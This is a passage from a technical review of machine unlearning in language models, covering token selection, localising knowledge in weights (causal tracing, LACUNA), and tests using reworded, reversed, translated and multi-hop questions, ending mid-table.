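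The keyword experiment does not test the claim either, because o1 chose the words by subject and nobody measured their frequency. Many of them are probably rare in everyday English, but rarity would be a poor sign of danger. The names of uncommon childhood illnesses are also rare, as is most of the vocabulary of harmless microbiology. A frequency threshold would therefore tend to separate technical writing from ordinary writing, but the developer needs to separate dangerous technical writing from safe technical writing.

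A direct test would need experts to mark the words in a document that convey hazardous knowledge, without using surprisal or frequency to choose them. Researchers could then compare the marked words with unmarked technical words from the same document and with similar words from harmless articles in the same field. They would have to measure surprisal in both a model that lacks the knowledge and one that has it, because memorisation hides the difference in the model that has it. Researchers have already used labelled spans in ordinary medical text to filter training data, so a first version of the test would not need hazardous documents.

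## Where the knowledge lies in the model's weights

Choosing tokens determines where the forgetting signal comes from, but not which of the model's weights it changes. A token-targeted method multiplies each token's gradient $g_t$ by the token's score $z_t$, but every gradient still has an entry for each weight in the model. A localised method selects among the model's weights instead, with a mask $m$ that is 1 for the weights that may change and 0 for the rest. A method that did both would take the step

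$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\;m\odot\sum_t z_t\,g_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose $z_t$ is 1 for "Trieste" and 0 for every other token. The sum then has a single term, but that term still has entries for weights in every layer, including many that have little to do with Ada Quill's birthplace.

If a fact is stored in particular weights, changing only those weights might remove it thoroughly without affecting other knowledge. This requires a reliable way to find those weights. It also requires that the weights storing a fact are the best ones to change, which several experiments have called into question.

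### Finding a fact in the weights

Most large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the representation at each position separately. Many researchers think that the MLPs store most of a model's facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, write the output of an MLP as

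$$M(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

Each value vector $v_i$ is a fixed row of weights, and $m_i(x)$ is how strongly the input $x$ activates it. On this view, Quill's birthplace is stored in the value vectors that her name activates.

Causal tracing is a common way to look for such a place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but restores the original MLP outputs at one position in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

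$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, the effect would be about one half, suggesting that those layers carry much of the information. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) still selects its layers this way, and found the large effects concentrated in a block of consecutive layers.

Gradient attribution identifies the weights that a training step would change most. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) use it in a method called MemFlex. They replace the answer to a forget-set question with a random one, compute the gradient, and average it over five replacements. They do the same for questions whose answers the model should keep. MemFlex then updates only the modules (blocks of weights within a layer) where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain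 gradient.

### Success away from the located weights

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing finds the right place to change a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, completed correctly, and used an editing method called ROME to replace each with a false one. ROME changes a single MLP matrix, and its designers had chosen layer 6 from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

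At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little with three other editing methods and in four variants of the task, including one that erases a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. It accounted for at most a further 3.2% of the variation in all these tests. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others supply. They studied only short factual prompts in English, and no model larger than GPT-J.

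Lee, Hwang and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that causal tracing identifies the wrong location, by choosing in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They first trained a model on only TOFU's retained authors. They then taught it about the authors to be forgotten while allowing only a random 10% of its value vectors to change, so whatever it learned at this stage had to be in those vectors. Finally, they made the model unlearn those authors, once by updating the same vectors and once by updating a different random 10%.

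The table shows how well each method combined forgetting with retention over the whole course of unlearning. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, right vectors | Llama-3.1-8B, other vectors | OLMo-2-7B, right vectors | OLMo-2-7B, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
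| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). In a separate test with ordinary TOFU models, three localisation methods, including an adapted version of MemFlex, did worse than choosing value vectors at random.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of weights. When they updated other vectors, the vectors that had learned the forget set kept exactly the same values, so those updates must have counteracted the stored knowledge without changing it. The scores are therefore weak evidence of removal, because they measure the model's outputs and did not distinguish counteracting the knowledge from changing it where it was stored. The experiment did not test whether the facts returned after further training.

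### Targeting the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location does matter, but that causal tracing picks out the wrong components. They build on earlier work that divides factual recall into stages. When a model processes an athlete's name, MLPs in its early layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the representation of the name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final output, so it can favour the extraction stage. Changing that stage may block one form of answer but leave the fact available for other forms.

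To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's representations. In Gemma-7B, the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7, so they updated only the MLPs in those layers. The next table gives results for making models forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns show how often the model still gave the right sport, first in the prompt format used for unlearning and then in multiple-choice questions. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

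| Weights updated | Original format (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

When attribution patching was used to choose which weights to update, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still chose it in about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Updating the lookup MLPs suppressed both kinds of answer. This method's advantage over updating all the weights (11.0% compared with 19.6%) was much smaller than its advantage over attribution patching. Compared with updating all the weights, poor localisation therefore weakened unlearning much more than good localisation improved it.

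The results after further training are similar. Guo and colleagues replaced the sports of selected athletes with wrong ones, trained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes, and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original answers returned when they had edited weights chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when they had edited the lookup MLPs. However, the appendix describes several simpler choices, including random components and all the weights, as competitive with the lookup MLPs on this test. On a broader set of facts, no more than 7% of the answers returned for any choice of weights, so the test could not distinguish between the choices.

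Guo and colleagues therefore agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Their case for editing the lookup stage is strongest when the edited model is asked questions in a different format, and weaker when the model is trained further.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) adds evidence, from models that handle both images and text, that location can matter. Applying NPO only to the MLPs with the largest tracing effects produced substantial forgetting while retention stayed high, but retention collapsed when the same number of layers was chosen at random. Tracing also showed a strong peak in the attention modules, but updating those caused little forgetting, so tracing alone would not have identified the right target.

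*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives a reason localisation might work better for facts than for skills. Training can shift a skill to different components, so an earlier map of the model can go out of date. The paper argues that the MLP components behind factual knowledge move much less. It supports this by comparing unlearning on WMDP's biology material with unlearning a skill that depends mainly on attention.

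### LACUNA

Guo and colleagues had to infer where their models stored each athlete's sport. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) note that checking one attribution method against another shows only whether the two agree. They avoid this problem by choosing which individual weights will store the data before training the model on it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also chose the location in advance, but they used whole value vectors.

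Boglioni and colleagues used 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as an email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a separate, random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers of the network. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of profiles and ordinary text. Text about a group's profiles could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. The models' general ability changed little. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise the profiles well enough to be useful.

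Three groups supply the forget set and the other three the retain set. For each type of detail, the benchmark uses 200 profiles that the model had memorised, half to forget and half to keep. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much it had changed, by whether the change reversed the one made by training on the profiles, or by how the change compared with that in a control model. For each method, they reported the highest AUROC from any of these scores for ranking the forget set's weights above the others.

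They tested three existing methods, SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not need the original model as a reference and adjusts for answer length. AlphaEdit is an editing method descended from ROME. For comparison they built OracleGrad, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set but can change only the weights assigned to the forget set. The table gives the results for email addresses in the 1B model.

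| Method | Localisation AUROC | Forget-set tokens still correct (%) | Retain-set tokens correct (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |

SimNPO removed most of the correct answers but changed the weights that held the knowledge only slightly more than the others. This was true for every type of detail and both model sizes. SimNPO's AUROC ranged from 0.512 to 0.516 and OracleGrad's from 0.910 to 0.915, while the other two methods scored 0.500 or 0.501. In the 7B model, SimNPO also lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

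Even OracleGrad has an AUROC below 1. It can change only the weights in the forget set's share, so some of those weights probably stayed the same. If about 17% of them did, the AUROC would be about 0.915.

The existing methods score low partly because of the benchmark's design. LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random through the network, so every large module contains roughly the same proportion of them. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole modules, so they could get a high AUROC only by changing the group's weights more than the other weights in the same module. Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision inside the chosen modules, and it was no better.

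SimNPO can change any weight, but it does little to target the ones that changed when the model learned the answer. Its gradient depends on how a weight affects the answer now, and weights that didn't change then can still affect it strongly. Boglioni and colleagues also tried assigning whole attention heads and MLP neurons to each group, and the models memorised the profiles about equally well. They chose scattered weights for the benchmark because these require no assumptions about the model's architecture. A version with whole neurons might have been a fairer test of methods that select larger units.

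### What leaked after further training

Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further on data about other invented people and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once under repeated questioning. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the fewest profiles, SimNPO somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex a large share. They take this as encouraging evidence that changing the right weights erases knowledge instead of hiding it.

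The results for the other types of detail complicate this reading. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted further training as well as OracleGrad did, although its AUROC was barely above 0.5. In the 7B model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all. A method can therefore resist this test without selectively changing the right weights. The 7B model also leaked much less overall than the 1B model. Boglioni and colleagues do not know whether larger models are more resistant or the test was too weak for them.

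The comparison also lacks a control. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its loss and the weights it may change, and Boglioni and colleagues did not run OracleGrad's loss on an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did include such a control and found no benefit from using the right weights, but they did not train the models further. So neither experiment shows whether the right location by itself makes forgetting last. Running OracleGrad on randomly chosen weights and repeating the leakage test would answer this.

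### Storage and the best place to intervene

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that finding where a model stores a fact and choosing which weights to update are separate problems. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. A localisation score identified which route had been used with an AUROC of 0.981. They then used NPO to unlearn 36 facts through each route.

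The better route matched the place of storage for only 17 of the 36 facts. Updating the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36, so the number of matches depends mainly on how many facts were stored in the adapter, and 17 is about what we would expect if half of them were. The experiment is good evidence that the best route need not be the place of storage, but it compares only two routes, one of which was almost always better.

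The best choice of weights also changed with the unlearning loss. Qian and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting weights on LACUNA's 7B model, scoring each by how much the model forgot minus the damage done. One causal method ranked first with NPO but eighth with SimNPO, while another rose from eighth to second. A score designed to find where the model stored the knowledge ranked sixth with both losses.

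Random selection ranked ninth of the ten methods with NPO and last with SimNPO. The methods selected whole columns of MLP matrices, and LACUNA scatters the forget set's weights so that each column holds a similar share. The gains over random selection must therefore have come mostly from something other than finding those weights. On a dataset derived from TOFU, random selection ranked third with both losses, which fits the results from Lee, Hwang and colleagues.

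As an alternative, Qian and colleagues propose ranking groups of weights by the predicted effect of the update itself. For each group $g$, they estimate from gradients how far a small step would improve forgetting ($e_F$), harm retained knowledge ($e_R$), harm other protected behaviour ($e_P$) and change unrelated behaviour ($e_N$). The score is

$$s(g)=\frac{e_F-\max(e_R,\,e_P,\,0)}{|e_N|+\epsilon}$$

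where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A group that stores the fact still gets a low score if changing it would damage too much else. This is close in spirit to the retain conflict that Yüce and colleagues defined for tokens, which also weighs forgetting against harm.

The full method, which can also revise its selection during training, beat random selection on the TOFU-based data by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. On LACUNA, it beat the chosen comparison methods with both losses, but five existing methods had higher averages than it did when they used OracleGrad's type of loss. Qian and colleagues conclude that evidence about storage is useful but should not be the only basis for selection. They leave stronger attacks on the forgotten knowledge to future work, so their results concern the balance between forgetting and damage and do not contradict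 LACUNA's findings on leakage.

### Token-targeted methods and knowledge learned naturally

LACUNA did not test any method that selects tokens, so it does not show whether better token selection would also concentrate the changes in the right weights. Token selection might help somewhat, because leaving out "was" and "in" removes their gradients from the update, and with them some changes to weights that mainly serve grammar. But the gradient from "Trieste" still reaches weights throughout the model, and a token's score does not favour the weights that changed when the model learned the fact. SimNPO's result also suggests that the benefit would be limited. It spread its changes almost evenly, even though LACUNA's answers are short strings such as an email address, in which nearly every token carries the information to be removed.

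Lee, Hwang and colleagues provide the nearest direct evidence, since one of the methods they tested, WGA, weights tokens individually. WGA did no better with the right value vectors than with others. However, it is poor at finding knowledge-bearing tokens, so we don't know whether accurate token labels would change the result. A fuller test would use LACUNA to compare all four combinations of tokens (labelled or all) and weights (right or random).

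Planted knowledge may also differ from knowledge a model learns naturally. Boglioni and colleagues forced each group of profiles into 5% of the weights, and an unrestricted model memorised more profiles, which suggests that ordinary training uses more of the network. They acknowledge that models may not always store memories in a few places. If natural knowledge is spread through the network, there may be no small set of weights that holds it for a method to find.

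Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, studied knowledge that models learned in ordinary training. They identified value vectors linked to hundreds of concrete concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the concepts when the model was in use. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. These results give some support to the view that location matters for lasting removal, at least for concepts that have an identifiable vector. They do not show how much of a model's knowledge is stored in such vectors.

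Another problem is that hazardous knowledge overlaps with harmless science. In LACUNA, the profiles to forget and the profiles to keep have separate weights, so OracleGrad can't directly alter the weights assigned to the profiles it should keep. A model that learned dangerous and ordinary biology from the same kinds of articles probably has no such division. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines this overlap separately from location. Given the same data, models whose forget-set and retain-set knowledge shared less structure forgot with less damage under all three unlearning methods tested. So even if researchers knew exactly which weights store a model's hazardous biology, the model might also need those weights for medicine.

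Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine what the model learns from it to chosen weights from the start, as the training method SGTM does. Developers would then know where that knowledge is without searching for it.

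## Asking in other words and through chains of facts

Unlearning trains the model on particular sentences, whichever tokens and weights a developer selects. A user can ask for the same fact in many other ways, so a test that repeats the training questions may overestimate how much the model has forgotten. Researchers have reworded, reversed and translated the questions, and have asked others that depend on the forgotten fact without asking for it directly.

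### One wording among many

A forget loss makes particular tokens less likely after a particular text. For the invented author Carmen Montenegro, it makes "Historical" less likely after a question about her genre and the words "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of". If a user instead asks what sort of books she is known for, the model might begin its reply with "Her novels usually take place in". The forget loss never acted on the token after these words, so the model may still complete the sentence with "past centuries".

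The original question also has more than one possible answer. If $A$ is the set of all answers that give the fact away, the probability that the model reveals it in reply to a question $q$ is

$$P(\text{fact}\mid q)=\sum_{a\in A}p_\theta(a\mid q)$$

Unlearning one question-answer pair directly lowers one term of this sum for that question. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model answers "Historical Fiction" with a probability of 0.90 and "historical novels" with 0.05. If unlearning lowers the first to 0.01 and most of the lost probability moves to the second, raising it to 0.80, the model still reveals the genre 81% of the time. Zhai and colleagues designed PALU's loss to avoid such shifts to a synonym.

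Forgetting usually spreads somewhat to other wordings, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested unlearned models on the questions used for unlearning and on separate questions about the same claims in different words. The models made many errors on the first group and far fewer on the second. They retained the most on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

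Testing a model with one rewording of a question is less strict than testing it with many, since the model may fail on one version and succeed on the next. *SAUL* (2026) created one new version of each TOFU question, with a different sentence structure and almost no phrases in common with the original.

### Counting the worst case

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) proposed such a test in *Unlearning That Lasts*, along with an unlearning method called JensUn. They changed how the questions are asked and how the answers are marked.

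Many benchmarks score answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer in the same order. A correct answer in different words can therefore get a low score. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. Asked what Azkaban is a prison for, a model that replied "Wizards and witches who have committed crimes" would score only 0.12 against the reference answer, "magical criminals". Singh and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each reply was correct. On 360 replies that people had also marked, its judgments matched theirs far better than ROUGE-L did.

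For each fact, several language models wrote different versions of the question. Singh and colleagues put each version to the unlearned model, both alone and in a longer prompt. If $J$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a fact is the highest mark over all versions $q_i$:

$$J_W=\max_i J(q_i)$$

The fact therefore counts as forgotten only if the model fails every time. Singh and colleagues argue that the purpose of unlearning justifies this strictness, because a person who asks a company to delete private information does not want it to appear in reply to one question in fifteen.

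Taking the maximum also gives a model more chances to guess. With 15 versions of a question and two prompts for each, a model that guessed correctly 1% of the time would get at least one of 30 independent attempts right 26% of the time. If the question were yes-or-no, at least one guess would almost certainly be right. Many TOFU questions are yes-or-no questions, so Singh and colleagues built a new dataset, Less Prominent Facts (LPF), with 100 facts to forget and 500 to keep. The facts come from five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and the answers are names, dates or places that a model is unlikely to guess.

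On LPF, the worst-case count raised the measured knowledge of the original model by 31% and that of unlearned models by up to 43%. On RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, the increases were 17% for the original model and 6% to 28% for unlearned ones. The worst-case count also found more remaining knowledge than RWKU's own adversarial questions, which already include rewordings and translations. The increase for the original models shows that a model sometimes fails to give a fact it knows, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence of forgetting.

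The next table gives the share of facts each model still revealed under the worst-case count. Retain accuracy is an average over rewordings, and a win rate of 50% again means the model's replies are as good as the original model's.

| Method | LPF facts still revealed (%) | LPF retain accuracy (%) | LPF win rate (%) | RWKU answers still revealed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 50 | 78.6 |
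| Gradient ascent with retain term | 2.0 | 46.8 | 22 | 22.1 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 27 | 50.4 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 10 | 42.7 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 37 | – |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 48 | 6.1 |

Several methods did well on LPF, where the training set contained five rewordings of each question and the test used others. NPO left far more knowledge intact on RWKU, where the training text was paragraphs about each person instead of questions. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of facts, so the training text may not explain the whole difference. Still, the LPF results show that forgetting can extend to new wordings when the training data includes varied wordings.

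JensUn trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed phrase, "No idea", and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The refusals rarely spread to related questions that the model should answer. Of 4,000 replies to such questions, 4.2% were refusals or degenerate text.

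Passing this test does not prove removal, because a model that has learned to refuse a subject consistently will also score zero. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), for example, describes a method that steers the model's internal activity away from the answer while it is responding, instead of retraining it. A gate first matches each question to a group of forget-set topics. On a 1-billion-weight Llama model, the results were identical for original and reworded questions. The gate recognised the reworded questions, but the knowledge presumably remained in the weights.

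### The same score on exact wording

Yüce and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of test can change the ranking of token-targeted methods. They scored each method both by the exact wording of the TOFU answers and by a version of the worst-case test. The exact-wording score uses extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can write the rest word for word. If an answer has $T$ tokens and the model needs the first $k$ of them, then

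$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k}{T}$$

The answer about the invented novelist, "Ada Quill was reportedly born in Trieste.", can be counted as eight tokens, including the full stop. A model that can finish the sentence after the first four has an extraction strength of 0.5. If the model always replaces the full stop with an exclamation mark, it scores 0 because it never reproduces the ending exactly, even though it still gives her birthplace.

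The exact-wording score is the average extraction strength on the retain set minus the average on the forget set. The other columns come from the judge and reworded questions, as in the earlier comparison of token weights and losses. Net quality is the forgetting score minus retain damage.

| Method | Exact-wording score | Forgetting | Retain damage | Net quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram assistants | 0.559 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
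| WGA | 0.696 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 35.4 |
| ATWU | 0.717 | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

FUNDIAL, which targets nouns, and ATWU, which learns its token scores during unlearning, score nearly the same on exact wording. On reworded questions, ATWU's net quality is more than twice as high as FUNDIAL's. Almost all of this difference comes from forgetting, since the two methods damaged the retain set about equally. On the reworded questions, FUNDIAL also scores below the n-gram assistants, which had the lowest exact-wording score in the table.

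FUNDIAL may have made the stored nouns unlikely enough to break the exact match while leaving the model able to express the fact in other words. Yüce and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also chose each method's settings by its exact-wording score, so different settings might have improved FUNDIAL's results under rewording. But a developer who tuned a method by that score and reported no other would have seen no sign of a problem.

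### Reversed and translated questions

A question can also be reversed. Peleg and colleagues tried to make a model forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. They asked how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and also which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. When the training data contained no reversed questions, NPO left 16% of the facts accessible through direct questions but 92% through reversed ones. With a richer training set that included reversed questions, the share accessible through reversed questions fell to zero.

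The 92% is probably higher than the share of facts that survived, because the answer to every reversed question is the disaster or the shuttle, and a model could often get such a famous answer right from the subject alone. The richer training set also differed in other ways, including harmless uses of the word "Challenger", so reversed questions may explain only part of the improvement.

Translation changes nearly every token in a question while keeping its meaning. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) uses versions of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. Lizzo and Heck's unlearning method, UNLEARN, finds and removes the directions in the weights that represent the targeted material. Of the methods they compared, only UNLEARN passed TOFU's forgetting test in English at their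 threshold, a p-value above 0.1.

After UNLEARN removed 20 authors from a Llama 3 model using English text, the model also passed the test in Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but it failed in Hindi written in its own script. Bilingual reviewers had approved at least 94% of the sampled examples in both versions of Hindi, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the difference. The two versions contain the same words but different tokens, and the model may have passed in Latin letters because an author's name written that way shares more tokens with the English forget set.

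The experiment tested one unlearning method on invented facts. Scoring results as pass or fail at a fixed p-value can also make a small difference look large. But Lizzo and Heck found further evidence that models store facts partly in a form shared by several languages and partly in forms specific to each. Removing the shared directions caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language.

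### The words a model relies on

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for a reason why models stop answering questions after unlearning. They measured how much each token in a question supports the model's answer. If $\text{LP}(x,y)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in answer $y$ given question $x$, the contribution of token $x_i$ is

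$$C(x_i,y)=\text{LP}(x,y)-\text{LP}(x\setminus x_i,\,y)$$

where $x\setminus x_i$ is the question without that token. A large positive value means that the answer becomes much less likely when the token is missing. For "Where was Ada Quill born?", the tokens "Where", "Quill" and "born" would probably have high values. Zhang and colleagues call the tokens with the largest contributions key tokens. These are words in the user's question, whereas the knowledge-bearing tokens that unlearning methods try to select are words in the forget set.

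The researchers then tested six unlearning methods, comparing each question's key tokens before and after unlearning and counting how often the two sets were similar. The table gives separate averages for questions the unlearned model still answered correctly and questions it now got wrong.

| Questions about | Similar key tokens, still correct (%) | Similar key tokens, now wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
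| News articles | 69.6 | 35.4 |
| Harry Potter novels | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| WMDP biology | 24.3 | 18.0 |

When a model seemed to have forgotten a fact, it was usually giving less weight to the words that had supported the right answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works largely by disrupting the link between these words and the answer. Much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge could still be drawn out of the unlearned models.

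The shift in focus may be a result of forgetting as well as a cause. Zhang and colleagues calculate the key tokens for whatever answer the model gives, and a wrong answer may depend on different words simply because it is a different answer. The evidence is also weakest for hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, the key tokens stayed similar in only about a quarter of the cases where the model still answered correctly, so the measure hardly distinguishes remembering from forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format makes a model depend less on particular words in the question.

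They also examined cases in which unlearning had destroyed a model's general ability. In the examples they show, the model ignored every token in the question and wrote nonsense. They blame the standard forget loss for penalising ordinary words along with the target words, and others make the same argument for token-targeted unlearning. But none of the six methods in the study selected tokens, so the study does not show whether selecting them would prevent the collapse or leave less knowledge behind.

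### A chain of two facts

Some questions require a model to combine facts. Suppose a model has learned that Ada Quill was born in Trieste, and also knows that Trieste lies on the Adriatic Sea. It can then answer the multi-hop question "On which sea does Ada Quill's birthplace lie?" Researchers write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and join two facts when the object of one is the subject of the next:

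$$(\text{Ada Quill},\ \text{birthplace},\ \text{Trieste}),\quad(\text{Trieste},\ \text{sea},\ \text{Adriatic})$$

A developer who wants the model to forget Quill's birthplace would apply the forget loss to "Trieste". The fact that Trieste is on the Adriatic belongs in the retain set, since it is ordinary geography. If the model had completely forgotten Quill's birthplace, it could no longer combine the two facts to reach "Adriatic".

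Lowering the probability of "Trieste" may not have this effect, because the model can answer the longer question without writing that word. If the lookup stage that Guo and colleagues targeted survives unlearning, the model may be unable to name Trieste but still use it to identify the sea.

However, a correct answer does not always mean that the first link survived. The model may have read separately about Quill's childhood on the Adriatic, or it may guess the sea from the fact that she spoke Italian. The last answer in a chain is often a country or continent, which is easier to guess than a town.

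A model can also deduce a forgotten fact from a chain of facts it still knows. If the retain set includes the facts that Quill was born in the same town as her brother and that her brother was born in Trieste, a model can work out her birthplace. A model retrained on the retain set alone, which is the usual standard for forgetting, could do the same. A developer who wants to meet a stricter standard would have to remove some of the supporting facts too.

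### From Breaking Chains to larger benchmarks

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) describe *Breaking Chains* as the first study of unlearning multi-hop knowledge. They adapted MQuAKE, a set of linked facts and questions made for testing knowledge editing. Their forget questions joined 2.3 facts on average, usually including only one that the model was supposed to forget. They trained two models to forget the individual facts, then tested them on both the facts and the chains.

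Without further training on the retain set, all the unlearning methods made the models collapse. The next table shows NPO's scores with that training. Each score is a probing accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first.

| Model | Forget set, direct | Forget set, multi-hop | Retain set, direct | Retain set, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
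| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, original | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, NPO | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |

The Llama model had forgotten only about a third of the direct facts, so it is unsurprising that many chains survived. The Phi model lost more than half of the direct facts, yet its score on chains containing a forgotten fact rose, probably because the extra training improved its answers to this type of question in general. It did almost as well on these chains as on chains with no forgotten facts.

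Probing accuracy may overstate how well the Phi model could write the answers. The overlap between its replies and the correct answers fell from 52.6 to 26.9 on the affected chains, and from 53.8 to 31.9 on the others. The model had therefore become worse at writing multi-hop answers in general, and forgetting the individual facts added little to that decline. Larger forget sets lowered scores on the affected chains, but also on chains the model should have kept.

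Choi and colleagues proposed MUNCH, a filter that divides a multi-hop question into simpler ones and has the original model answer each. If the unlearned model is very uncertain about any of these answers, MUNCH refuses the whole question. This reduced the leaks, but the developer has to keep running the original model, which still has all the knowledge.

Later tests found similar weaknesses with other data. *OFMU* (2025) found that NPO and SimNPO did worse on TOFU when questions needed two or three steps or were in a second language. RMU also failed on indirect questions about the Challenger disaster.

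### PALU and questions that need several steps

The *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* benchmark of Qian and colleagues gives direct evidence about a token-targeted method because it includes PALU. Zhai and colleagues designed PALU to apply the forget loss only to the first few tokens of each sensitive span. They had evaluated it on TOFU and MUSE, neither of which was designed to test chains of facts.

The benchmark compares six unlearning methods on three models: gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, PALU, task vectors and attention shifting. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important tokens in the forget set.

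For each type of question, Qian and colleagues calculate the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed:

$$\text{FQ}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

The table gives this share as a percentage, first for direct questions and then for simple chains like the one about Quill's birthplace. A negative value means accuracy rose.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
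|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 → 82.8 | 29.3 → 24.1 | 17.6 → 34.1 |
| NPO | 71.9 → 60.6 | 28.4 → 25.3 | 58.9 → 65.9 |
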